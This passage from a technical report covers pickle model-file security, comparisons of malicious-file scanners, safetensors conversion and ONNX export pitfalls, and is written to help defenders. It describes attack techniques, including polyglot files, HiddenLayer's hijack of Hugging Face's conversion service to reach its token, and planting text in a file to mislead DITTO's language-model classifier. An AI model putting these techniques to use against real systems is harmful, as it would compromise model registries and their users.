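| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

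In this test, PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's loader came entirely from the four libraries, out of fifteen, whose models that loader always refused. Among those four, it did very well on flair but poorly on YOLO, partly because YOLO files sometimes use a different name for a class than the library's source code does.

The 62.3% figure for PyTorch's loader is also low compared with the team's survey, in which about 85% of repositories had no refused files. The test included many models from a few libraries with unusual classes, 51 of them from YOLOv11, so the survey is a better guide to how often the loader refuses popular models.

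PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to produce a list, which has to be redone only when the library changes. Loading took about 2.6% longer on average, but the team compared it with the slower version of pickle written in Python, so the slowdown would probably be greater for a program that normally uses the C version. The team had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them.

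The main remaining weakness is that an attacker may be able to misuse permitted functions by calling them in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments. PickleBall permitted between 61 and 64 calls for each library, though the harmless models used no more than 11. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that did this, but the malicious files in their test were not designed to defeat PickleBall. PyTorch's loader has the same weakness in principle, though its list of permitted functions is shorter.

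### How scanners judge a file

A scanner has to decide whether a file is dangerous without letting the file do any harm. The table shows the main approaches.

| Approach | Example | What triggers a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Denylist | ModelScan | A callable on a list of dangerous ones |
| Approved list | Fickling | Any callable that is not on a list of safe ones |
| Both lists | PickleScan | A listed dangerous callable, or an unknown one |
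| Learned classifier | SafePickle | A mix of opcodes that resembles known malicious files |
| Tracing a real load | ModelTracer | A suspicious request to the operating system |
| Tracing a simulated load | DITTO | A use of callables that a language model judges malicious |

A denylist can never be complete, because any of Python's many libraries might contain a dangerous function. In Kellas and colleagues' test, ModelScan missed nine of the 84 files, five of them because they used functions not on its denylist.

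An approved list avoids that problem, but its usefulness depends on what its developers include. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes a list for machine learning. The company examined 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories and approved only imports that could not run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other objects, or start another load. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the harmless ones. Trail of Bits made the malicious files by adding harmful code to harmless models, so they may have been less varied than real attacks. Fickling can also enforce the list during loading, so it can serve as a restricted loader as well as a scanner.

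SafePickle ignores the names of callables. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, calculate what share of a file's opcodes each type accounts for:

*f*ᵢ = (number of opcodes of type *i*) / (total number of opcodes)

They trained several classifiers on these shares, using 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. The best one caught 87.5% of the malicious files in its test set and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. On the PickleBall models, which it had not seen in training, it caught 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones. PickleScan did better on those models, catching 97% of the malicious files and wrongly flagging about 7% of the harmless ones.

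Ohayon and colleagues' headline comparison makes SafePickle look better than it is. They give it an F1 score of 90%, against 63% for the best existing scanner. (F1 falls when a tool misses malicious files or raises false alarms.) But their reported error rates produce 90% only if the F1 scores for harmless and malicious files are averaged, whereas their score for PickleScan is for malicious files alone. Scored the same way as PickleScan, SafePickle would get about 82%, which is still well ahead. Their ModelScan results are also doubtful, because they report that it flagged every harmless PickleBall model, whereas Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged 6% of almost the same set.

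A classifier of this kind also can't show a reviewer which call is suspicious, so it gives staff little help in deciding what to do about a warning. It could still be an additional signal, since it takes less than a millisecond per file.

Casey and colleagues' ModelTracer loads the file and records the system calls made during loading. In Kellas and colleagues' test, it raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the 84 malicious files, partly because it doesn't flag file reads or writes. Loading the file runs any malicious code in it, so ModelTracer is safe to use only on an isolated machine.

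DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, follows a pickle's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones. It uses the normal loading software, such as PyTorch, to find the pickle inside a model file, then intercepts the pickle before it runs. When an opcode would import or call something outside an approved list, DITTO creates a placeholder that records the callable, its arguments and the earlier steps that produced them. These placeholders form a trace of what the file would have done.

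Most steps in a trace are an ordinary part of rebuilding a model. DITTO keeps only the steps connected to a suspicious callable, which reduces the average trace from 2,995 steps to 404. A language model then classifies those steps by whether they look like normal loading. It can pass a YOLO model that uses getattr to fetch one of its own methods and still flag a file that uses getattr in an attack.

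### Error rates in the October 2026 study

Qin and colleagues compared DITTO with ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Coverage is the share of files that a scanner finished analyzing, and the error rates apply only to those files.

| Scanner | Coverage | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 seconds |
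| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 seconds |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 seconds |

DITTO has by far the best results, but its developers built the benchmark. They included nine malicious files that exploit weaknesses they wanted DITTO to overcome, and 21 harmless files that Hugging Face's scanner had wrongly labelled "unsafe". Removing those 21 would lower PickleScan's false alarm rate only from about 29% to 27%, so the choice of harmless files doesn't explain much of the difference. A test on files the developers had never seen would still be more convincing.

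Fickling's result differs from Trail of Bits' figures because the two tests used different lists. Qin and colleagues used Fickling's default list, which permits only a few basic Python types, so nearly every real model triggers a warning. Trail of Bits used the list it had designed for machine learning. Anyone who installs Fickling to check models needs to select the machine-learning list.

DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model that reads the traces. The results in the table come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano instead, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those files were demonstrations that performed actions such as running a command to print a message, which the smaller model apparently classified as harmless. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes. An organisation would therefore have to repeat the test whenever it changed the language model.

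Some of DITTO's errors came from faulty reasoning. In seven of the 20 false alarms that the team examined from three runs, the language model described the file as behaving normally and then called it malicious. In the other 13, the trace didn't contain enough information for a confident answer. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted a simple attempt, but the team says more sophisticated ones might succeed.

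Researchers have repeatedly created malicious pickle files that scanners passed as safe, so a clean result is never proof that a file is harmless.

### When a scanner gives no verdict

A scanner can fail to analyse a file at all, and the usual error rates ignore those failures. *BEYOND F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, eBay, August 2026) studied this problem by testing the scanners ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit on artificial pickle and PyTorch files. It grouped variants of the same file, which left 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups.

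| Scanner | Groups with a verdict | Malicious groups caught | Harmless groups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 67 of 135 | 22 | 0 |
| Fickling | 110 of 135 | 60 | 50 |
| ModelAudit | 135 of 135 | 70 | 60 |

Every verdict from ModelScan was correct, so its F1 score was 100%. But it returned no verdict on half the groups, including 48 of the 70 malicious ones. A system that treated groups without a verdict as safe would have let all 48 through.

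Lan and colleagues suggest using another scanner as a backup, because Fickling and ModelAudit both caught all 48. This is weak evidence that either tool can tell malicious files from harmless ones, because Fickling flagged every group for which it returned a verdict, harmless or malicious, and ModelAudit flagged 130 of 135. The harmless files in this test also used custom pickling that a cautious scanner is designed to flag, so these rates don't predict how often the tools would flag real models.

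A promotion gate should refuse any file that its scanner can't analyse. That policy would considerably change how ModelScan and PickleScan compare on Qin and colleagues' benchmark.

| Scanner | Harmless files refused | Malicious files admitted |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | About 26% | 7 of 92 |
| PickleScan | About 30% | 0 of 92 |
| Fickling, default list | More than 99% | 1 of 92 |
| DITTO | Less than 1% | 0 of 92 |

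ModelScan has a low rate of false alarms, but a gate that also refuses the files ModelScan couldn't analyse would block almost as many harmless files as PickleScan does and still admit seven malicious ones.

### What each tool is good for

PyTorch's restricted loader is the only one of these tools that could reasonably replace a complete ban in production, and only for PyTorch files. The machine needs PyTorch 2.10 or later, with the environment variable set to force every PyTorch load to use the restriction. Additions to the approved list should go through code review, so that nobody approves a callable just to get rid of an error message. The organisation also has to block other ways of loading pickle, such as joblib, and limit the memory and processing time a load can use.

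PickleBall suits researchers who regularly use a library such as flair, whose models PyTorch's loader rejects. It is a research tool that needs some setup, and nobody has tested it against attackers who know which functions it permits, so researchers should still load untrusted models in a container. They could use Fickling's machine-learning list in a similar way for other pickle files, again loading untrusted ones in a container.

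Scanners are most useful for sorting files. PickleScan is fast enough to check every download, and an organisation can send any file it flags or fails to analyse to an isolated machine. DITTO can make PickleScan's warnings quicker to check, since its trace shows a reviewer what a suspicious callable would have done. The trace would also help someone decide whether to grant a pickle file an exception in production. A clean scan alone shouldn't be enough to move a pickle file into production.

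The restricted loader is also a good first step in a conversion job. If it accepts a file, the job can read the weights without running unapproved callables, then save them in a format that doesn't use pickle.

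## Converting weights to safetensors

Safetensors is the usual format for weights converted from a PyTorch pickle file. Production can load a safetensors file without a restricted loader because the file can't make the loader import or call anything. But the conversion job has to open the original pickle, so it still risks running malicious code.

### The file layout

Hugging Face's library documentation, *Crate safetensors*, specifies that a safetensors file has three parts in a fixed order. The first 8 bytes hold the header's length as a whole number, and the header follows as JSON text. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers, one tensor after another.

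Suppose a model has a single tensor called "weight", with two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the six numbers take 24. The whole file is 96 bytes long.

| Bytes | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 64, the length of the header |
| 8 to 71 | `{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}` and two spaces of padding |
| 72 to 95 | The six numbers, first row first |

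In the header, "dtype" is the type of number and "shape" gives the number of rows and columns. The two offsets mark where the tensor starts and where the next one would start, counted from the beginning of the data.

The library checks that these entries agree. For every tensor, the following must hold:

end offset − start offset = (product of the dimensions) × (bytes per number)

Here, 24 − 0 = 2 × 3 × 4. If the header gave the shape as [2,4], the tensor would need 32 bytes and the library would reject the file. It also rejects files with gaps between tensors, bytes left over at the end, or a header larger than 100 MB.

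Because the header gives exact positions, a program can read part of a model without reading the rest. In the example, it can go straight to the second row, which starts at byte 84. This saves time when several GPUs share a large model and each needs only some of the weights. Hugging Face reports that loading the language model BLOOM on eight GPUs took 45 seconds with safetensors, compared with 10 minutes with ordinary PyTorch files. Researchers who care little about security may convert their models just for the speed.

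### Why a correct reader has nothing to execute

A safetensors reader processes every file by reading the header, checking the sizes and copying the numbers into arrays. The file determines the names, shapes and numbers, but not which functions the reader calls.

In the pickle example earlier, the text "len" became a working function because an opcode made Python look it up. Safetensors has no such step, so it treats "builtins.len" as an ordinary tensor name. The header can also hold notes under `__metadata__`, but they must be plain text, and the library returns them as text.

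The code that reads the file still has to be correct. If it doesn't check the offsets, it might read outside the file's data. The main library is written in Rust, which normally turns such a mistake into an error instead of letting the program read the wrong memory.

Even a correct safetensors reader can load bad numbers. The library accepts NaN ("not a number") values and can't detect tampering with the weights.

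### The 2023 audit

Before making safetensors their default, Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the image-generation company Stability AI paid an outside firm, Trail of Bits, to review the library. Two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity.

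Most notably, the auditors found that the library accepted safetensors files with extra data added to the end. An attacker could therefore make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. A scanner might check the harmless safetensors model while another program loaded a malicious Keras model from the same file. The auditors demonstrated the technique by making their report both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing four example files. Hugging Face then changed the library to reject files with extra data.

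Another finding concerned headers that list the same tensor name twice. Hugging Face's library rejects these headers, but some JSON readers keep the first entry and others keep the last, so two programs could load different weights from one file. The specification now forbids duplicate names, though it warns that some readers may not enforce this. A promotion gate should therefore check files with the library that production uses.

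The auditors also recommended adding a fixed marker at the start of the file and replacing JSON with a stricter encoding. The format still has neither, so a gate that recognises safetensors files by their bytes has to test whether the first 8 bytes give the length of a valid JSON header.

Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings within about a month. It tried to fix the tenth by banning empty tensors, but reversed the change because PyTorch produces them. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* stresses that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. This is good evidence for the design, which is simple enough for two people to examine in a week, but weaker evidence for today's library, which has been changed over the several years since.

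One finding was about the conversion script rather than the format. The script loaded PyTorch files with unrestricted pickle, so a malicious model could run code during conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt. The auditors counted the finding as resolved, but the script still loaded files the same way.

### The PyTorch Foundation and PyTorch itself

On 8 April 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that safetensors had joined its PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the source code repository. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the project day to day, and existing files and programs work as before.

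The move makes it less likely that one company will abandon the format or change it to suit itself, which matters to an organisation that plans to keep models for years. The move doesn't make the library more secure. The project also plans to support more compact number types and faster loading onto GPUs, which will add code that the 2023 audit did not cover.

PyTorch's save function still uses pickle by default. Hugging Face says it is working with PyTorch's developers so that safetensors "may be used within PyTorch core", but gives no date. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model* (2026), two Hugging Face staff call safetensors' move to the PyTorch Foundation a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default".

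Support for safetensors is more advanced in PyTorch's tool for saving models spread over many machines. PyTorch announced that the tool could read and write the format, and its own fine-tuning library, torchtune, was the first to use the feature. At the time, the feature did not work well for checkpoints split into pieces, because a safetensors header has less room to describe the pieces than PyTorch's own format does. Some training software, such as the tool described in NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo Automodel*, writes checkpoints in both safetensors and PyTorch's distributed format.

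Hugging Face's own software has moved furthest toward safetensors. The *Hub Python Library documentation* lists safetensors as the default format for saving PyTorch models and says that a future version will remove the pickle option. Pepy, a site that tracks Python packages, counted about 93 million downloads of the safetensors library in 30 days in late 2026. That figure includes automated downloads by test systems, so it shows that much software depends on the library but doesn't measure how many people use it.

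### How a model could hijack the conversion service

Hugging Face runs a free conversion service for models on its site. Anyone can enter the name of any public repository, and the service downloads the pickled weights, loads them and saves them as safetensors. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or ignore.

Hugging Face's *What is safetensors ?* told users that anything bad in a pickle file would affect the hub, not their own computers. In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that a problem on the hub could affect everyone. Its *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that the hub's conversion service used the same script the auditors had warned about. HiddenLayer submitted a model containing its own code, which the service ran while loading the model. The code then contacted a server outside Hugging Face.

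The service ran in a container, which protected Hugging Face's other systems, but the container held the access token of the official account that opened the pull requests. With that token, an attacker could have proposed altered weights to any repository on the site under a name that owners trusted. HiddenLayer says it did not take the token.

HiddenLayer also built a simplified copy of the service and found that code from one visit stayed active for later visitors. On the real service, one malicious model might have altered every model that other people converted afterwards. HiddenLayer found that Google and Microsoft had accepted the official account's changes to some of their repositories, but reported no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness.

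HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) suggest that Hugging Face then released a corrected version, which might explain a jump in conversions on 27 March 2024, though they had no firm evidence for this. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has also used its restricted loader by default for the loading call that HiddenLayer exploited.

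Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* still recommends the hosted service as the easiest option and suggests running the script locally for larger models. Running it locally moves the risk to the user's machine. HiddenLayer warned that a hijacked service could also steal the access token of a user converting a private model, so an organisation has good reason to build its own conversion job.

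### A safer conversion procedure

The service's main weakness was that the same program opened untrusted files and held the credentials for publishing the results. An organisation can avoid this by splitting the work into three jobs.

| Job | Opens the pickle? | Has credentials? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert | Yes | No | Writes the weights to a safetensors file |
| Check | No | No | Validates the new file and tests its predictions |
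| Publish | No | Yes | Records hashes, signs the new file and adds it to the registry |

The conversion job runs in a disposable container with no network connection, and each model gets a new one. For a file that contains only named weights, the conversion takes a few lines:

```
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file, load_file

old = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True, map_location="cpu")
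copies = {name: tensor.clone().contiguous()
          for name, tensor in old.items()}
save_file(copies, "model.safetensors")

new = load_file("model.safetensors")
assert new.keys() == old.keys()
for name in old:
    assert new[name].dtype == old[name].dtype
    assert torch.equal(new[name], old[name])
```

The first command after the imports loads the pickle with the restricted loader and puts the tensors in CPU memory. The next command gives each tensor its own block of memory, with its values in the order safetensors requires. After saving, the program reads the new file back and stops if any name, data type, shape or value differs from the original. A full training checkpoint needs one more step to extract the weights and leave out the optimiser's state.

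The comparison should be exact. If the team also wants to shrink the model by storing its numbers with less precision, it should do that separately, so that rounding differences don't mask a conversion error. This program rejects a perfect copy if the tensors contain NaN, because NaN doesn't equal itself. Comparing the tensors' bytes avoids the problem.

If the restricted loader refuses the file, staff can review the callables the file needs and approve the harmless ones. They can also load the file without restrictions, but must then assume that malicious code controlled the container. Such code could alter the weights and make the comparison above succeed anyway.

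The checking job can catch some of this tampering without loading the pickle. It can extract the blocks of raw numbers from the PyTorch file's ZIP archive and compare their hashes with those of the tensors' bytes in the safetensors file. For ordinary tensors, the hashes should match. A match doesn't prove that the original numbers were correct or that every block has the right name in the safetensors file.

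The job should therefore also compare the new model's predictions with researchers' recorded results. Different processors may round differently, so the team needs to decide in advance how large a difference it will accept.

Finally, the publishing job records the hashes of both files and adds only the safetensors file to the production registry. Staff should delete the pickle file from anywhere production can reach, but they can keep a copy in research if someone may need to resume training or repeat an experiment. On Hugging Face and similar sites, a file deleted from the current version remains in the repository's history, and a program can still download it by specifying an older version.

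### Tensors that share memory

Many language models use one large matrix twice, first to turn words into numbers and later to turn numbers back into words. With 50,000 words and 1,000 numbers for each, the matrix takes 200 MB. PyTorch's save function stores it once and records that two names refer to the same memory, but the safetensors format has no way to record this.

Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors* gives several reasons why safetensors doesn't support shared tensors. Some other machine-learning libraries, such as TensorFlow, don't have them. Sharing also complicates loading one tensor at a time, because a program may load a shared matrix under one name, then move or change it before loading it under the other. Hugging Face says sharing would not be a security risk and that it might reconsider its decision.

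There are two common ways to convert such a model.

| Method | Size of the matrix on disk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Save a copy under each name, as in the program above | 400 MB | Later training may change the two copies separately |
| Save it under one name, with the library's save_model function | 200 MB | A program that expects both names reports one as missing |

The second method works if the program loads the file with the matching load_model function. That function checks the model's own code, finds that the two names share memory, and fills both from the one stored matrix. With an ordinary loading function, a developer may see the error about a missing tensor and turn it off. If the code doesn't connect the two names, the missing tensor then keeps its random initial values, and the model gives poor answers.

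Shared memory can also make a pickle file much larger than the model needs. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, saving a tensor of 5 numbers cut from one of 999 stores all 999. The converted file would hold only the 5, so a large drop in size doesn't prove that a conversion has failed. HiddenLayer found that Hugging Face's converter rejected any result whose size differed from the original by more than 1%, which could block a correct conversion like this one.

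The problem sometimes pushes people back to pickle. In *RuntimeError When Saving Phi 3.5 Vision Due to Shared Tensors*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user could not save a Microsoft model as safetensors because its text and image parts shared a matrix. The error message suggested turning off safe saving, which would have produced a pickle file, and the user was unsure what that would mean.

### How public repositories converted up to 2024

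Casey and colleagues studied how owners of older models responded to safetensors. In August 2024, they searched 996,939 Hugging Face repositories for those that were created before the format came out in September 2022, had changed in 2024, and contained a model file. They were able to study 1,032 of these. They downloaded every version that added or changed a model file and identified each file's format mainly from its bytes.

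Separately, they collected about 43,600 pull requests that Hugging Face's conversion tool had opened across 35,094 repositories.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes) that added safetensors | 418 of 4,889 |
| Share of those 418 that came from the conversion tool | 95.7% |
| Converted repositories that kept the old PyTorch file | 98.7% |
| The tool's pull requests that were still open | 83.5% |
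| The tool's pull requests that owners had accepted | 13.9% |

Owners of existing models thus rarely converted them by hand. Instead, they accepted a safetensors file made by the tool, and almost never deleted the original pickle file. Casey and colleagues recommend deleting it because someone may still load it by accident.

The large share of open pull requests is harder to interpret. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may not trust the tool or the format. But many owners had never asked for a conversion, and some had probably stopped maintaining their models. Acceptance also rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. A user can still load the converted file directly from an open pull request, although nobody in charge of the model has approved that file.

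The sample of 1,032 repositories probably overstates how many old repositories converted to safetensors. Accepting a pull request changes a repository, so one untouched for years could enter the sample just because its owner converted it in 2024. The sample also contains no models first uploaded after safetensors came out, so it can't show how quickly developers of new models adopted the format.

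### Why a converted model may behave differently

Some developers told Hugging Face that their models got worse after conversion. Casey and colleagues read the 27 pull requests on which people had left at least two comments, along with 418 discussions on Hugging Face, GitHub and the programming site Stack Overflow. Developers described corrupted files and models that failed to load or performed worse. In one case, the converted file seemed to produce the original model's answers instead of the refined version's.

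Casey and colleagues take this as a sign that safetensors may sometimes damage a model's weights. Their evidence is thin because they collected complaints but did not compare weights before and after conversion. The format stores the same numbers that PyTorch had in memory, so mistakes outside the format itself are a more likely cause.

| Likely cause | What the user sees | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
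| The loading program ignores the missing name of a shared tensor | Much worse answers | Treat every missing name as an error |
| Someone updated the pickle but not the safetensors file | Answers from an older model | Compare every tensor, then delete the pickle |
| The converter saved the numbers with less precision | Small differences | Compare the number types |
| The upload stopped early or damaged the file | The model does not load | Compare hashes |

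Casey and colleagues themselves warn that a safetensors copy can become outdated. The problem is easy to miss because Hugging Face's Transformers library loads the safetensors file by default when a repository also has a pickle. An owner who uploads better weights only as a pickle may test that file and find it works, while most users keep loading the old weights.

In a discussion about shared tensors in one of their repositories, Hugging Face's developers confirmed that the conversion tool compared the original and converted models' outputs, but not their intermediate results. Checking every tensor as well as the outputs would close much of that gap.

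### What safetensors leaves out

In Hugging Face's own comparison of formats, safetensors falls short only on flexibility, because it cannot carry custom code. Anything in the pickle other than the weights has to be stored elsewhere.

| What the pickle may have held | Where it can go |
|---|---|
| The architecture | Source code in the production program or in a library it uses |
| Settings, such as the number of layers | A JSON file |
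| Preprocessing steps | Source code, with word lists and scaling values in JSON |
| The optimiser's state | A second safetensors file for its tensors and JSON for the rest, kept in research |
| Other Python objects | A format made for them, or code that rebuilds them from plain data |

For a small image classifier, the JSON file might look like this:

```
{"architecture": "small_cnn",
 "image_size": 64,
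 "pixel_mean": 0.48,
 "labels": ["cat", "dog"]}
```

The production program reads the name "small_cnn" and looks it up in a short list of architectures its developers have written and reviewed. It builds an empty model from the matching code, loads the weights, and resizes and scales each image using the values in the JSON file. It should never import a module named in the JSON file, since that would recreate the weakness in MLflow's settings files.

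These files have to stay together because a wrong pixel_mean would not raise an error. The registry should treat the weights, settings and source code version as one release, with a hash for each file.

This arrangement suits neural networks, whose architecture developers normally write as code before training. It suits a scikit-learn decision forest much less well, because training also determines the structure of the trees. Safetensors could hold the trees' numbers, but someone would have to write and maintain code to rebuild the forest from them. It is usually easier to export the forest's whole computation as a graph.

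## Exporting whole models to ONNX and similar formats

Exporting a model to ONNX saves its calculations along with its weights, so production systems can run the model without its Python code. However, the exporter has to translate every calculation, and a faulty translation can produce a file that loads normally but gives wrong answers.

### What production needs to run an ONNX file

Each node in an ONNX file's computation graph names an operator, such as addition or matrix multiplication, and lists its inputs and outputs. To make a prediction, production uses a runtime, a program (such as Microsoft's ONNX Runtime) that reads the graph and carries out its operations. The runtime already contains the code for the standard operators, so the file only has to name them.

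Production needs the source code of a model's architecture to run it from a safetensors file, but needs only a runtime to run an ONNX model. Scikit-learn's guide counts this as an advantage because researchers can upgrade their libraries without affecting production. It also warns that ONNX doesn't support every scikit-learn model and that custom models take extra work.

### Exporting a small layer

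A linear layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and then adds a constant called the bias. Suppose a layer has two inputs, the weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5:

*y* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5

For the inputs 3 and 4, the result is 2.5. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides a converter's work into five stages. The table shows one way a converter could handle this layer.

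| Stage | What the converter does with the layer |
|---|---|
| Loading | Follows the layer's code with an example input and records one PyTorch operation, "linear" |
| Node conversion | Replaces "linear" with three ONNX operators: Transpose turns the row of weights into a column, MatMul multiplies the inputs by it, and Add adds the bias |
| Optimisation | Transposes the weights once and stores the result, so the graph no longer needs Transpose |
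| Export | Writes the graph and the weights to disk |
| Validation | Checks that the graph follows ONNX's rules and that it also returns 2.5 |

Node conversion is difficult because PyTorch and ONNX divide calculations up differently. For example, ONNX needs two operators to find the largest number in each row and its position, which PyTorch can do with a single function. ONNX's operators also change between versions. By 2023, ONNX had released 18 versions of its operator set, with 149 additions and 217 updates, so the exporter has to choose a version that the production runtime supports.

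In PyTorch, one command runs all five stages:

```
torch.onnx.export(layer, (example,), "layer.onnx", verify=True)
```

According to PyTorch's *torch.onnx* (2025), the last option makes the exporter check the new model with ONNX Runtime. It is off by default, so a team that leaves it out gets no comparison with the original.

The exporter needs a working model in memory. If the model comes from a pickle file, the export job has to load that file, so it needs the same isolation as any other conversion job. A team that has already converted the weights to safetensors can avoid loading the pickle file by building the model from reviewed source code, loading the safetensors weights, and exporting the result.

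### How an export can lose part of a program

Some exporters use tracing, which means running the model on an example input and recording the operations. Tracing can miss code that the example doesn't reach. This model doubles its inputs if their sum is positive and otherwise reverses their signs:

```
def forward(self, x):
    if x.sum() > 0:
        return 2 * x
    return -x
```

If the example input is (3, 4), the sum is positive and the exporter records only the doubling. For the input (−3, −4), the original model returns (3, 4), but the exported model returns (−6, −8).

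PyTorch's older exporter, which was the default until version 2.9 according to PyTorch's release notes, could lose a branch in this way. The newer exporter also removes Python's branches and loops from the graph, but it records the conditions under which this is valid. It normally stops with an error at a branch like this one, because future inputs could take either path. The developer can then rewrite the branch with the function torch.cond, which puts both alternatives in the graph.

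The new exporter's `fallback` option switches to the old exporter if the new one fails. The export could then produce a model with a missing branch instead of a useful error message. The option is off by default and should stay off in conversion jobs.

Both exporters can also turn values that used to vary into constants. According to PyTorch, the new exporter hard-codes any argument that is not a tensor. If a translation model takes the target language as text and someone exports it with "French", the exported model will always translate into French. The exporter also records the size of the example input, so a model exported with one image may fail on a batch of ten unless the developer specifies which dimensions can change.

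### How often exports fail

Jajal and colleagues studied these failures by surveying 92 engineers, analysing 200 old problem reports, and converting several thousand models.

Of the 54 engineers who answered the survey's question about problems with ONNX, 32 (59%) had encountered some. Nineteen reported crashes, and the same number reported that the converted model performed differently from the original. The engineers were Hugging Face users, and 4% of those invited took part, so the survey gives only a rough idea of how common these problems are.

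The 200 problem reports came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Half concerned the PyTorch converter and half the TensorFlow one. Node conversion accounted for 148 of the failures (74%). In 112 cases (56%) the converter crashed, and in 65 (33%) it produced a valid file that gave wrong results. These are shares of reported failures that developers had fixed, so they don't measure how often exports fail.

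The team's own tests give a better idea of that rate. The team tried to convert both the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of 1,761 Hugging Face models. They also generated thousands of artificial networks with random combinations of operators.

| Outcome | Real models | Artificial models |
|---|---|---|
| Conversions attempted | 3,522 | 3,544 |
| Failed in Hugging Face's export tool, before reaching the converter | 798 | Tool not used |
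| Failed in the converter | 85 | 802 |
| Converted, but did not load in ONNX Runtime | 46 | 1,498 |
| Loaded, but gave different outputs | 20 | 320 |
| Gave matching outputs | 2,573 | 924 |

Only 0.8% of the real models that loaded gave different outputs, compared with 26% of the artificial ones. Most failures with real models were also easy to notice, because the export stopped or the file didn't load.

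The test counted any difference of 0.0000001 or more as a mismatch, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so some of the mismatches may be harmless rounding. The test could also miss errors, because the team ran each real model only on the sample inputs its owner had supplied, which might never reach a missing branch.

Unusual sequences of operators were a better clue to the mismatches than unusual individual operators, since the correct models used nearly all the same operators. Of the 320 artificial models that gave different outputs, 312 contained a sequence that also appeared in another mismatched model but in no correct model. The converters' own tests covered few of these sequences. A team with an unusual architecture therefore has more reason to test its export thoroughly than a team with a standard one.

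### What has changed since

Jajal and colleagues collected their problem reports in 2023, so their percentages describe PyTorch's old exporter. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) reports more recent and more encouraging results. Rane converted four image classifiers and a model that judges the sentiment of sentences, using ONNX Runtime, NVIDIA's TensorRT and two converters for phones. In all 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision, the converted model made the same decision as the original on every one of 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences.

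These were five well-known models, so the result doesn't show that the converters handle unusual ones. Rane also ran into five converter defects while following the official instructions. Two appeared only when the runtime tried to load the finished file, so a test has to include loading and running the model.

Software that captures PyTorch programs as graphs still contains errors. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) analyses 116 bugs that made PyTorch's compiler, a tool for speeding up models, give wrong results. The paper's testing tool found 23 more. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) examines TorchDynamo, the part of the compiler that captures the program. In some cases, TorchDynamo skipped the programmer's error-handling code. The ONNX exporter uses TorchDynamo only if its first method of capturing a model fails, so these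 studies don't measure how often ONNX exports go wrong.

AI agents can now repair some failed conversions. In *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026), an agent was preparing an image-enlarging model for a specialised chip when a conversion tool gave several outputs the same name. The agent renamed the outputs and put the operations back in a valid order, although its instructions didn't cover this error. Other agents did less well in *AIPC* (2026), a study of model deployment on Qualcomm chips. Some tried one fix after another without checking each result. Others saved altered ONNX files and worked from those, which made the steps from the original model hard to reproduce.

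An agent's repair can also change what a model calculates. The safest approach is for the agent to edit the conversion script instead of the exported file, so that a reviewer can read the change and rerun the whole conversion. The finished model needs the same tests as any other.

### How rounding can change a decision tree's answer

A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests, such as whether a number *x* is at most 0.1. The result of each test determines which one comes next, so a tiny rounding error can lead to a completely different prediction.

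Computers commonly store numbers in 64 bits, which hold about 16 significant digits, or 32 bits, which hold about 7. If the rule is *x* ≤ 0.1, an input of 0.1000000005 fails in 64-bit arithmetic because it is slightly too large. In 32-bit arithmetic, the input and the 0.1 in the rule both round to about 0.10000000149, so they are equal and the input passes.

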